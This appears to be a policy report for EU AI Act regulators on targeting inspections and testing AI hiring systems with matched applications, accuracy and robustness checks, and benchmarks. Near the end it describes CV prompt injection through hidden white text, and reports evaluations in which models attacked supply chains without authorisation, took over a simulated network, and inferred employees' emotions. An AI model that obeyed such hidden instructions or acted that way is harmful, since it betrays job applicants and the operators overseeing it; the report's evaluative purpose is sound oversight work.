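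Each x is an input and each b is its weight. If an input rises by 1, the odds of a violation (the probability of a violation divided by the probability of none) are multiplied by e^b. A critical violation at the last inspection (weight 0.427) and a licence to serve alcohol (weight 0.411) each multiply the odds by about 1.5. The licence has a positive weight because restaurants that serve alcohol had more violations in the data, not because alcohol makes a kitchen dirty.

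Choosing which outcome to predict needs more thought than choosing the formula. If an AI authority trains a model to predict any breach of the law, the model may rank a provider with an incomplete declaration of conformity above one whose AI system discriminates, because paperwork errors are more common. *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, a study of water pollution enforcement in the United States, found that such design choices can create or reduce unequal treatment of different communities.

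The amount of data needed is a bigger obstacle. At 20 inspections a year, an authority would need more than 850 years to collect as many results as Chicago used. A simpler model could be built with a few hundred results, but even 300 would take 15 years. For high-risk systems under the AI Act, authorities can start collecting results in December 2027 at the earliest.

The targeting models described below come from inspectorates for workplaces, water, waste and restaurants, not from AI regulators, so their results are only indirect evidence for AI regulation. Those inspectorates have decades of records and can often see a violation when they visit, whereas somebody has to test a CV sorter to find out whether it is biased.

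### Gains in simulations

Most published gains come from simulations, in which researchers use old records to estimate what inspectors would have achieved with a different selection.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and, together with state agencies, can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). For years, OSHA surveyed employers in hazardous industries and listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates. If a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software chose some at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this lottery as an experiment, which gives its findings an unusually good basis. The main sample contained 16,141 cases from the lists of 2001 to 2010, according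 to the appendix.

OSHA selected workplaces for inspection by lottery, so those it selected were comparable with those it did not. Comparing the two groups showed that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

Johnson and colleagues then simulated other ways of choosing workplaces. One model predicted how many injuries each workplace would have, and another predicted how many injuries an inspection would prevent there. These predictions can differ because a dangerous workplace may ignore its inspectors. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using the second model, and nearly that many by using the first. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), they estimate that the gain could have been up to 16,000 fewer injured workers and nearly $1 billion in benefits over the decade. A model trained only on the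 earlier lists, from 2001 to 2006, gave similar benefits when used to choose from the later ones.

A much simpler rule, picking the workplaces with the most past injuries, would have done nearly as well. It would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries as OSHA's actual inspections did, according to the passage of the study that Conversable Economist quotes. Part of the gain therefore probably came from replacing a lottery among listed workplaces with a ranking, and little of it required machine learning. An authority that cannot train a model could use a similar rule, but it would need counts of harm as reliable as OSHA's injury figures, and the incident reports described earlier are much less complete.

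The largest simulated gain is in water pollution inspections. US regulators oversee more than 300,000 facilities under the Clean Water Act and inspect fewer than 10% of them a year (Stanford University, 2018). In *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018) used facts such as a facility's location, industry and inspection history to predict whether it would fail an inspection. They calculated that regulators could detect over seven times as many violations by moving inspections to the facilities with the highest predicted risk.

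*Innovations in Environmental Compliance*, from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, describes the same study as showing that regulators could double the number of violations they detect. The two figures probably describe different plans. A regulator would gain most by sending every inspector to the riskiest facilities, but in practice each state has its own budget and every facility should face some chance of inspection. Both figures are also estimates that depend on the model's predictions for facilities nobody inspected, so errors in those predictions would make the estimated gains wrong.

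Chicago's simulation avoided that problem by reordering inspections that had already taken place. According to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, inspectors visited 1,637 establishments in September and October 2014 and found critical violations at 258 of them, 141 in the first half of the period. If they had followed the model's ranking, they would have found 178 in the first half, and they would have found establishments with critical violations about seven and a half days earlier on average.

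Even this assumes that a restaurant would have had the same result on a different day. Kannan and colleagues found that temperature violations are more common in summer, so a visit in early September may not be equivalent to one in late October.

### Results in the field

After Chicago started using its model, it became harder to tell whether the model helped. Kannan and colleagues compared inspections before and after January 2015, using records of about 50,000 routine inspections and 17,000 that followed complaints. They reasoned that if the model helped inspectors catch problems earlier, inspectors responding to complaints should have found fewer violations than before, or at least no more. Violations became more frequent in both types of inspection. Inspectors may have become stricter, or the mix of restaurants may have changed, so the data do not show whether the model led to earlier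 discoveries.

The best field evidence comes from hazardous waste inspections. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worked with researchers at the University of Chicago on a model that predicts where inspectors will find severe violations. In a simulation, the model raised the share of inspections that uncover a severe violation by 46%, according to *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*. An earlier estimate, from the UChicago Energy & Environment Lab (2019), was that the model would find 214 more severe violators in about 1,190 inspections, or 18 more per 100.

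The simulation's data covered only about 2% of sites, and inspectors had not picked those sites at random, so nobody knew whether the model would work on the rest. According to the UChicago Energy & Environment Lab, regulators remained unconvinced. The researchers therefore ran a field test over several years. EPA staff chose half of the facilities to inspect, and the other half came from the model's ranking, according to Bay Area Science. The hit rate was 79% higher for the model's half (82% higher, according to the Lab's web page). The EPA then decided to use the model nationwide.

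In the EPA's test, the gain in the field exceeded the simulated gain. Chicago's experience suggests that other inspectorates should not count on this, so the test is more useful as an example of what an authority should do before it relies on a ranking. An AI authority could run a small version with ten systems chosen by its inspectors and ten taken from the ranking.

A risk ranking also helps only if inspectors follow it. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a proposed randomised trial in which EPA inspectors would get access, at different times, to a model for air pollution. The researchers estimate from a simulation that the model could almost double the detection of violations. The simulation assumes that inspectors follow the model, but real inspectors may trust their own judgment more.

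Other inspectorates are making similar changes. Envirotec's *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non-compliance* (August 2026) reported that the UK regulator was replacing routine, time-based inspections with a more dynamic, risk-based approach. The agency plans to search companies' waste returns for anomalies and use economic data to spot firms whose insolvency could cause environmental damage. An AI authority might also find economic data useful, since a provider running out of money may stop maintaining a product that employers still use.

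### What a better ranking is worth

Suppose 40 of the 400 recruitment systems are seriously defective. If the authority picks 20 systems at random, it will find two defective ones on average, with about a 12% chance of finding none. If it picks the 20 using a ranking with a precision of 30% for serious defects, it will find six.

The 30% figure is an assumption. It cannot be confirmed from the EPA's 79% gain, because that gain was measured against the choices of experienced staff, who presumably did better than chance. If an AI authority's inspectors were right 17% of the time, the same relative gain would raise that rate to about 30%.

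Finding six defective systems instead of two is a large improvement for inspectors, but most applicants would hardly notice it in the first year, because 20 inspections are too few to find most of the defective systems. About 38 of the 380 uninspected systems (10%) would still be defective after 20 random inspections, compared with 34 (9%) after 20 inspections chosen from the ranking.

Judging a tool by its precision can also obscure how much harm inspectors find in total. From November 2016 to March 2017, Chicago tried FINDER, a system that flagged restaurants by combining Google users' searches for symptoms of food poisoning with data on where they had been. According to Kannan and colleagues, inspectors found critical violations in 52.3% of the 132 inspections it prompted, compared with 22.7% of 9,495 routine inspections. FINDER was more than twice as precise, but it accounted for about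 69 offending restaurants, while routine inspections found more than 2,100.

Some defective systems also matter more than others. A sorter that processes 500,000 applications a year can do more damage than six small products combined. If the authority multiplies each system's estimated probability of a serious defect by the number of applicants it handles, it will choose a different 20 systems to inspect, with lower precision but probably more benefit for applicants. The workplace study suggests also favouring providers that are likely to correct a fault once inspectors find it.

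### Results exist only for inspected systems

A targeting model is trained on inspection results, but an authority that inspects 20 of 400 systems a year has no results for the other 380. If the authority chose the 20 because of complaints, the model learns which of the systems with complaints are defective, but nothing about defective systems that nobody complained about.

The gap can then perpetuate itself. Suppose the 400 systems are half video-interview tools and half CV sorters, and that 10% of each kind are seriously defective. In the first year, inspectors are suspicious of video tools, so they inspect 15 of them and only 5 CV sorters. There is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five sorters is defective. If so, a simple model trained on these results would estimate the risk of CV sorters at zero, and next year's ranking would contain only video tools. Inspectors would find defects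 in some of them, which would seem to confirm the ranking. The 20 defective CV sorters would stay on the market, and the authority would have no evidence in its files that the model was wrong.

A model that used raw counts of defects would be even worse, because inspectors examined three times as many video tools as CV sorters.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024) describes the same feedback loop in algorithms that select people for fraud checks. If claims from one country get more scrutiny, investigators find more fraud in them, and a retrained algorithm will direct still more scrutiny to that country. Chicago is less prone to this problem because its model changes only the order of the visits, and the city eventually gets a result for every restaurant. For most AI systems, an authority's ranking would determine whether they are inspected at all.

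Even existing inspection results depend partly on the inspector. To protect its inspectors' identities, Chicago sorted them into six colour-named groups according to how often they reported critical violations. In the training data, the "purple" group reported a critical violation in 41% of inspections and the "brown" group in 2%. The model's most influential input was which group the restaurant's last inspector belonged to. The model assigned about 17 times higher odds of a violation to a restaurant last visited by a purple inspector than to an otherwise identical one last visited by a brown inspector.

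Kannan and colleagues considered this unfair to restaurants, which cannot choose their inspector. It also affected customers. In *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, Singh, Shah and colleagues (2022) simulated the model's schedule over 16 periods and compared nine areas of the city. In two of them, inspectors would have found critical violations at least ten days later than the city average, largely because the inspectors there reported fewer violations. Under the original schedule, all nine areas were close to the average.

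Singh and colleagues got better results by changing how the city used the model than by retraining it. They either hid the inspector's group when calculating the scores or used the scores only to reorder each inspector's own visits.

An AI authority should expect similar differences between inspectors, especially while there are no technical standards. If one inspector records a missing bias test as a serious defect and another records it as a gap in the paperwork, the predictions of a model trained on their reports will partly depend on which inspector is assigned. The authority could measure these differences by having two inspectors independently assess some of the same systems.

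### Providers adapt and products change

A ranking can also lose its value because providers respond to it. Suppose that providers who publish a bias test have fewer defects in their systems, and the authority lowers their risk scores. Other providers will notice and publish tests too, including superficial ones. Publishing a test will then no longer distinguish careful providers from careless ones, even though the link was real in the training data. Inputs that a provider can easily change are the most vulnerable to this, so an authority may keep some of them secret.

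Johnson and colleagues looked for evidence that employers under-reported injuries to stay off one of OSHA's lists and did not find it. A workplace with an injury rate just above the list's cut-off was about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than one just below. If employers had under-reported to avoid the list, an unusual number of workplaces would have had rates just under the cut-off, but there was no such cluster.

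Employers would have found it difficult to exploit the cut-offs, because OSHA usually changed them each year and applied them to injury rates from two years earlier. It also audited a random sample of employers' reports and imposed large fines for false ones. Providers of AI systems would have more discretion, because they make the initial decision about whether a fault caused harm on a large enough scale to report. The OSHA result therefore supports auditing providers' reports rather than assuming they are honest.

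New products are hard to rank because they have little history. A start-up's first CV sorter has no past breaches and few complaints, so many rankings would place it near the bottom. An established product raises a similar problem if its provider replaces the underlying model, because inspection results from two years ago may be a poor guide to how it now treats applicants. An authority could give old results less weight after a major update, or reserve a few inspections for products less than a year old.

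Changes in the law can also make old inspection results less useful. In July 2018, Chicago adopted a new food code with different categories of violation. A year later, Kannan and colleagues noted that there might not yet be enough results under the new code to retrain the model, since inspectors visit some restaurants only once every one or two years. They recommended matching the old violation codes to the new ones. An AI authority will face the same task when the missing harmonised standards are published and inspectors begin to measure accuracy or bias differently.

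### Random inspections as a check on the ranking

If the authority chooses some systems to inspect at random, it gets results from systems that the ranking would not have selected. In the earlier example, a few random inspections each year would eventually find a defective CV sorter and correct the estimate of zero. Stanford University also lists random selection and regular retraining as remedies for the limits of the water pollution model.

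In 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens argued for random samples in a text about organisations that use algorithms to select people for fraud checks. It had previously found discriminatory processing of personal data in the Dutch childcare benefits system. Most of its arguments for random samples also apply to a regulator that selects companies to inspect.

A random sample can expose a bias in the selection. In the Dutch authority's example, 95% of the claims that an insurer's algorithm selects come from people of one nationality, but that nationality accounts for only 15% of the fraud in a random sample. An AI authority could check in the same way whether its ranking selects start-ups or foreign providers too often. It would have to collect results over time, because 20 random inspections would uncover only about two defective systems, too few for such a comparison. The Dutch authority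 says that a sample can serve as a reference only if it includes enough cases.

A random sample also makes inspectors less likely to trust the algorithm blindly, provided that they don't know which cases were chosen at random. Kannan and colleagues raised a related concern about restaurant inspections in Chicago, where an inspector might guess that a restaurant scheduled early has a high risk score and judge it more strictly. An AI authority could give its inspectors a list of 20 names in random order.

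Finally, the sample provides a baseline for measuring the ranking's performance and adds unfamiliar problems to the data. Article 13 of Regulation 2019/1020 requires each member state to draw up a market surveillance strategy at least every four years and to include the available information on how common non-compliant products are. An authority cannot work out the rate of non-compliance from targeted inspections. If it finds defects in 30% of the systems it picked because they looked suspicious, the rate for the whole market could be 5% or 20%.

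Random inspections may do less than some people expect to deter companies that would otherwise feel safe at the bottom of the ranking. When OSHA used a cut-off to list workplaces for inspection, those just above it that escaped inspection had no fewer injuries the following year than those just below it, although they had faced a much higher risk of a visit. OSHA did not tell employers that they were on a list, so many may not have known. An authority that wants deterrence would at least have to announce that any provider can be selected at random.

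A random draw of systems to inspect must cover the whole market. OSHA's lottery selected only from workplaces already on high-risk lists, so OSHA could use it to measure what inspections achieve at dangerous workplaces, but not how many dangerous workplaces the lists had missed. Similarly, an AI authority that draws only from its register will learn nothing about unregistered systems.

### What random inspections cost

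Random inspections use capacity that could go to more suspicious systems. Suppose the authority wants to estimate the share of defective systems to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, and expects the share to be about 10%. For a very large market, the number of random inspections it needs is:

n₀ = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.05² ≈ 138

In a market of only 400 systems, each inspection covers a noticeable part of the whole, so the authority needs fewer:

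n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / 400) ≈ 103

At 20 inspections a year, this would take the authority's entire capacity for just over five years. The 103 inspections would uncover about 10 defective systems, while the same number of targeted inspections would uncover about 31 if the ranking kept its 30% precision throughout. By the end, many of the early results would be for product versions no longer on sale.

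The authority can instead divide its inspections between the ranking and the draw:

| Inspections a year from the ranking | Random inspections a year | Defective systems found a year | Margin of error for the defect rate after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6 | No estimate |
| 16 | 4 | 5.2 | About 13 points |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | About 8 points |
| 0 | 20 | 2 | About 5 points |

Four random inspections a year would reduce the number of defective systems found by 0.8 a year. If each of those systems did as much damage as the sorter that kept about 200 applicants a year from getting an interview because of parental leave, about 160 interviews would be lost for each year the faults went unnoticed. The real number is probably lower, because the authority would give up the last four systems on its list, which are usually less likely to be defective than the first four.

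The draw would give the authority only a rough picture of the market. The margin of error, 13 points, is larger than the defect rate, so after five years the authority could conclude little more than that most systems have no serious defects. The draw would still be a useful safeguard, because finding a defective system with a very low risk score would prompt the authority to check what was missing from its ranking.

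Checking the ranking against random selection also takes time. With ten inspections of each kind a year, the authority would expect to find three defective systems through the ranking and one through random selection. Yet in about one year in five, the random inspections would find at least as many as the ranking by luck. A single year's results could therefore easily lead the authority to abandon a good ranking or keep a useless one.

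Authorities could share the work of random inspections. The number needed for a given margin of error hardly grows with the size of the market, and providers often sell the same software in several countries. If all 27 EU member states drew from a common list and used the same test methods, about 140 inspections would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points for the whole EU market. That is five or six inspections per country. An authority that carries out 20 a year could finish its share in one year and keep most of its capacity for the systems it suspects.

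## Testing an AI system's behaviour

Once an authority has chosen a CV sorter to inspect, it has to find out how the sorter treats applicants. The provider may state in its documents that the sorter ignores age and sex. If the authority has access to the sorter, it can check this by running applications through it and comparing the results.

### What an authority can demand

Under Article 74 of the AI Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the provider of a high-risk system must give the authority full access to its documentation and to the data used to train, tune and test the system. The authority may ask only for what is relevant and necessary to its task. Where appropriate, it can get access remotely, for example through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data.

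Read literally, that paragraph covers the documents and data but not the running system. To run the system, the authority can use its general powers under EU market surveillance law to acquire samples of a product, under a cover identity if it wishes, and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act adds that it may do this remotely. For an online CV sorter, the sample could be a subscription in the name of a small employer, so the provider would have no chance to prepare a special version for the inspectors. The AI Office has a more explicit power to order a company to provide access to a system it supervises and explain it.

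Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

- it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements;
- it has exhausted the tests and audits that are possible with the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

An authority that opened an inspection by asking for source code could therefore expect a refusal. It must also request only data that are strictly necessary, keep them confidential and delete them once it no longer needs them.

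Many CV sorters run on another company's general-purpose model, and the start-up that sells the sorter may know little about that model. If the authority has made all appropriate efforts and still cannot get the information it needs to finish its investigation, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The Office has some leverage because the Commission can fine the model's developer just for refusing an information request, as Stan reported.

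Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a system if the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has breached anti-discrimination law. The market surveillance authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the requesting body closely.

### Outputs, records and code

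These kinds of access answer different questions:

| Material | What the authority can learn | What it cannot learn from this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for test applications | Whether the sorter treats particular applications differently | How many real applicants resemble them, and why the scores differ |
| Data and logs | How real applicants fared, which version was running, which groups were rare in the training data | How the same applicant would have fared with a different trait |
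| Code and internal parameters | Which information the sorter uses, which rules its programmers wrote | How often a fault changes the result for real applicants |

Inspectors can discover from outputs alone that the sorter gives lower scores to people who took parental leave. They need the logs to learn that about 4,000 such applicants a year go through the system, and they might find in the training data that past recruiters rarely hired people with gaps in their employment. The Act requires companies to keep logs under their control for at least six months, so an authority that takes a year to reach a complaint may find that the logs have been deleted.

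Source code is most useful when programmers wrote the rule. A line that deducts ten points for every gap of more than six months would show the cause. If the sorter learned the pattern from data, no such line exists, because the pattern is in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Article 74 mentions source code but not parameters, so a provider might dispute whether it has to hand over the parameters.

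Even with access to a model's parameters, inspectors may struggle to explain a particular score. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, found no adequate tools for explaining what large language models write, and warned that the models' explanations of their own answers are often unreliable. An inspector who asks a system built on such a model why it rejected someone should treat the reply as a claim to be tested.

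Inspectors can also miss faults if they test only part of a product. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), which it issued as a data protection authority and not as a market surveillance authority, points out that one AI system can contain several models. A video-interview tool might use one model to turn speech into text and another to score the text. If inspectors tested only the scoring model, with perfect transcripts, they would miss a fault in how the first model transcribes a regional accent.

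### Matched applications

In a matched test, the authority makes two copies of each job application and changes one protected trait in one of them, for example by replacing a man's first name with a woman's. It runs both copies through the sorter for the same vacancy, with the same settings and competitors. Since nothing else differs, a consistent gap between their results must come from the change.

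Researchers run similar tests on language models. Guldimann and colleagues use one benchmark that measures how much a model's estimates of people's incomes depend on their sex, and another that compares the recommendations a model makes to people with different protected characteristics.

Suppose an authority sends 1,000 pairs through a CV sorter, which recommends whom to invite for an interview:

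| | Woman's copy invited | Woman's copy not invited |
|---|---|---|
| **Man's copy invited** | 240 | 60 |
| **Man's copy not invited** | 20 | 680 |

The sorter invites 300 of the men's copies (30%) and 260 of the women's (26%). In 920 pairs, both copies got the same result, so the evidence of unequal treatment comes from the other 80. The gap and its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance from one test to the next, are:

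Gap = (60 − 20) / 1,000 = 4 percentage points

Standard error = √(60 + 20 − (60 − 20)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.89 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 2.3 to 5.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A first name can suggest age, class or origin as well as sex, which can distort the test, so the authority should use many different names. Some sorters also give the same CV different scores on different runs. Inspectors can measure this by submitting some pairs of identical CVs. If 3% of those pairs get different results, random variation could account for about 30 of the 80 pairs above. But it would favour men and women about equally, so it would not produce a split of 60 to 20.

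A result like this is strong evidence that the sorter treats women worse because they are women. Under EU law, this is direct discrimination, which is allowed only in narrow exceptions. But the test does not show that any real woman lost an interview, since recruiters may have corrected the ranking. It also does not prove a breach of the AI Act, which places duties on the provider. According to Guldimann and colleagues, these include examining the data for possible biases and documenting potentially discriminatory impacts. If the provider did not document a gap that inspectors found with 1,000 pairs, the authority has good reason to ask how the provider looked for bias.

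The name test can also miss a harmful effect. A sorter that ignores first names but marks down parental leave would pass it, although the sorter harms more women than men wherever more women take the leave. To detect this, the authority would have to run a second test that changes only the reason for the gap in the CV. A difference in the results might raise a question of indirect discrimination. An employer can try to justify indirect discrimination as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, but the test would not show whether the justification holds.

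### Why a four-point gap may not be enough

Sometimes an authority has only logs and cannot change the applications in them. It might then draw 1,000 men's applications and 1,000 women's at random and find the same two invitation rates, 30% and 26%. These are independent samples, since no application in one has a twin in the other. The standard error of the gap is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 1,000) ≈ 0.020, or 2 percentage points

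The 95% interval is 4 ± 3.9 points, or about 0.1 to 7.9. It is more than twice as wide as the interval from the matched test, because the men and women now also differ in experience, education and everything else in their CVs.

The interval barely excludes zero, and would include it if the sorter had invited 299 of the men instead of 300. The size of the gap is also uncertain. The interval runs from 0.1 points, or about one fewer invitation per 1,000 women, to 7.9 points, or about 79 fewer. To reduce the margin of error to 2 points, the authority would need nearly 3,900 applications from each group.

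If the authority collected them and the gap remained at 4 points, it would know that the sorter invites men more often, but not why. The men in the logs may have had more of the experience the job requires. To check, the authority could compare men and women with similar qualifications, or turn some of the logged applications into matched pairs. EU anti-discrimination law sets no fixed percentage at which a gap becomes unlawful, so a gap whose interval excludes zero is not necessarily unlawful.

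An interval that includes zero does not prove fairness. With 100 applications in each group, the same four-point gap would have an interval from about −8 to 16 points, so the authority could not rule out a large gap in either direction.

As with continuous monitoring, inspectors who test many traits should expect some false alarms and treat a borderline result as a reason to collect new data on that trait.

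An authority also needs a rule for when to stop testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has released a tool called optstop that keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops once the estimates are precise or stable enough. An authority could use the same approach to put most of its test applications towards the traits with the widest intervals. It should not check the interval after every batch and stop as soon as the interval excludes zero, because it would then wrongly report gaps in fair products much more often than 5% of the time.

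### Accuracy compared across groups

A sorter can treat matched copies alike and still work worse for some people. For example, it might misread foreign diplomas, no matter who holds them. To detect this, the authority needs applications whose right answers it knows, such as a set that experienced recruiters have assessed independently.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 assessed applications, 900 have domestic diplomas and 100 have foreign ones. The sorter agrees with the recruiters on 828 of the 900 (92%) and 72 of the 100 (72%). Its overall accuracy is 90%, so the weaker result barely shows in the total. The figure for foreign diplomas is also less certain, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 81%, but even the top of that range is well below 92%.

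The authority also needs to separate the two kinds of error. If 50 of the 100 applicants with foreign diplomas were suitable and the sorter rejected 20 of those 50, it wrongly rejected 40% of the suitable applicants. In the other eight errors, it let unsuitable applicants through. Those errors waste a recruiter's time, but they keep suitable applicants from getting an interview only if places are limited.

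The least reliable part of this test is the set of answers treated as correct. If the authority took them from past hiring decisions instead of a fresh assessment, a sorter that copied past recruiters' prejudices would score very well. Recruiters may also disagree about who is suitable, so the authority should have at least two people assess each application and should report how often they agree. It cannot expect a sorter to agree with recruiters more often than they agree with each other.

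For traits such as ethnicity, the authority may not know who belongs to which group. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that providers now have a wider legal basis for using such data to detect bias. The authority can therefore ask providers for their method and results, then test the sorter on its own set of applications from volunteers who have stated their ethnicity.

Without a harmonised standard, inspectors will find it hard to argue that 72% is below the "appropriate" level of accuracy the Act requires. They can more easily check the system against the accuracy its provider claims, which, as Guldimann and colleagues note, the Act requires the provider to state in documentation for users. If the provider claims 90% for all applicants and careful testing shows 72% for a group the system is meant to serve, the authority can challenge the claim without first deciding what level would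 be appropriate.

The test also does not show what caused an unfair result. The EDPS lists several possible causes, including poor or biased training data, a model fitted too closely to its training data, a flaw in the algorithm and people misinterpreting the system's output. Each would need a different correction, and inspectors would have to go back to the data and documentation to tell them apart.

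### Altered inputs

The third kind of test measures robustness, which is how well a system handles changes to its input. Some changes should not affect the output. For example, a nurse is equally qualified whether her CV is a PDF or a scan, whether it lists her education first or last, and whether or not it contains three spelling mistakes.

Other changes should affect the score. It should fall if inspectors delete the nursing licence from an application for a nursing post, but not if they add a relevant qualification. A test needs both changes that should affect the score and changes that should not, because a broken sorter that gave everyone the same score would pass any test that checked only for stability.

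Guldimann and colleagues apply both ideas to language models. They check whether a model still answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the questions are paraphrased, contain misspellings or use dialect. They also check whether the model's answer changes when a small edit to the text changes the right answer.

If a sorter changes its recommendation for 40 of 500 applications (8%) after inspectors add spelling mistakes, the authority should also send the same 500 applications twice without any edits and count how many recommendations change. If 5 do (1%), the spelling mistakes probably account for about 7 of the 8 percentage points. The authority should also check whether the changes mostly lower applicants' chances. If so, the sorter could put people with dyslexia at a disadvantage, which would be a discrimination problem as well as a robustness problem.

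Some applicants deliberately alter their inputs. An applicant can hide an instruction in white text to rank their CV first, and a sorter built on a language model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Article 15 of the Act requires measures against inputs designed to make a high-risk system fail, so inspectors can reasonably include a few such CVs in their tests.

The same article requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, but sets no numerical threshold. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence of a breach when the altered input is common in real applications and an ordinary precaution would have prevented the failure. Inspectors can use the logs to estimate how common the input is. For example, an 8% failure rate on scanned CVs matters much more if half of all applicants send scans than if almost none do.

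### From legal articles to benchmark scores

Benchmark suites offer ready-made tests that software can run automatically, so an authority can assess more products than if it had to design every test from scratch. Some suites also link the results to the AI Act. The best documented is COMPL-AI, a suite for large language models that ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the Zurich start-up LatticeFlow AI released on 16 October 2024 (INSAIT, 2024).

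Its developers started from the six ethical principles in a recital of the Act, such as transparency and fairness. They grouped the Act's legal requirements under these principles and translated each requirement into technical properties that researchers already study. Then they chose benchmarks to measure each property. For instance, they use the altered-question test described above to measure the robustness that the Act requires. Each benchmark gives a score between 0 and 1, and the suite averages these scores at every level up to an overall score.

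Some requirements received no score. The principle of human oversight concerns how people use a system, so the developers found nothing to measure in the model itself. They also found no suitable benchmark for whether people can easily correct or reverse a system's results, or for how well a model's output can be explained.

The first results, from 2024, are now of historical interest because newer models have replaced all 12 that Guldimann and colleagues tested. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, with GPT-4 Turbo highest. No model scored above 0.68 for diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Smaller models did poorly on robustness and safety, where Mistral-7B scored 0.40.

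Mistral-7B still got 0.72 overall, because it scored 0.98 or more in two other areas. The developers used a simple average because the Act does not rank its requirements. But the Act does not let a provider offset a breach of one requirement by doing well on another, so a regulator should look at the separate scores and ignore the average.

Two of those separate scores were uninformative. Every model scored 0 for traceability because none had a built-in watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies text as machine-made. Every model scored 1 for protecting users' privacy, but only because the benchmarks could not detect memorised personal data in any of them. An authority could easily mistake that perfect score for evidence that the models protect privacy. It can guard against this by first running a test on a system in which it has planted a fault. If the test misses that fault, passing the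 test is weak evidence that another system is free of such faults.

In March 2026, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's project page, *COMPL-AI*, described a second version in progress. The new version replaces benchmarks that have become too easy or may have leaked into training data, and it will add risks covered by the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Nine of the 27 benchmarks listed measure general capabilities such as mathematics and coding, and two measure discrimination. The developers warn that scores from the two versions are not comparable, even on the same benchmark, partly because the new version uses a model's written answer, while the old one used the probabilities the model gave to each option. The public results have also lagged behind the market. In September 2025, the leaderboard's files, LatticeFlow's *compl-ai-board*, had not changed for about nine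 months.

Other test suites produce very different scores. MolTrust's *Frontier AI just got graded on EU law. Nobody passed* (2026), a company blog post, describes a leaderboard that the Aithos Foundation published in May 2026. The leaderboard rates how well 13 models, acting as agents in ten simulated scenarios, complied with parts of the AI Act and EU data protection law. The best model complied in 63% of cases and the worst in 7%. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) reports what it calls preliminary data on 17 models. Its top model scored 81 out of 100 on criteria such as respect for human rights principles and historical accuracy.

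These figures are compatible, because the suites test different models on different tasks, but they show that "63% compliant with EU law" has no agreed meaning. In the Aithos scenarios, models did things the Act bans in 80% of runs, such as inferring employees' emotions. The bans apply to companies that sell or use a system for such purposes. An authority can therefore use simulated runs as a warning of what a model might do, but whether the Act was breached would depend on what a company actually did with the model.

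For the authority in the running example, the main limitation is that COMPL-AI tests a language model in isolation. Guldimann and colleagues state that it is not official auditing software. A CV sorter adds its own instructions, data and cut-offs to the model, any of which could introduce a bias or remove one. If the model behind 30 of the 400 recruitment systems scored low for fairness, the authority would have a reason to test some of those 30 with matched applications, but the score would not be a finding against any of them.

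### Tests that a government body has run

Public bodies have begun to run their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems over two years by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often in simulations than the company's earlier models did.

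The institute is a research organisation outside the EU and does not enforce the AI Act. It tests mainly for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, rather than for unfair treatment of job applicants. Its methods are still useful to regulators. It publishes Inspect, the software that the new version of COMPL-AI runs on, and reports its own mistakes.

One of those mistakes affected a test from late 2026. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network, Zero Energy, that had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network in every completed run, without human help. But according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they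 started roughly where an attacker would be after first getting into the network.

Despite the error, the runs show that the models can take over a well-defended network from such a foothold, at least when nobody is watching for intruders. They do not establish whether the models could also have broken in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, which would answer that question.

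A test of a CV sorter can also go wrong without anyone noticing. If a script saved all the women's CVs as scans and all the men's as PDFs, inspectors might report sex discrimination when the sorter was only worse at reading scans. Inspectors could detect the mistake by running pairs of identical CVs, with the same name on both, through the same script, because the copies labelled as women's would still score lower. An authority that publishes the test set-up along with the result gives the provider a fair chance to find errors that the authority's staff missed.

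### Whether the result applies to the product in use

The version that inspectors test may not be the one that people use. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute tested a pre-release version of the newer model from 10 to 13 November, with its safeguards against hacking switched off. Thesis9 noted that OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards. The test is useful for knowing what the model could do if its safeguards failed, but it did not measure what an ordinary customer can get the model to do.

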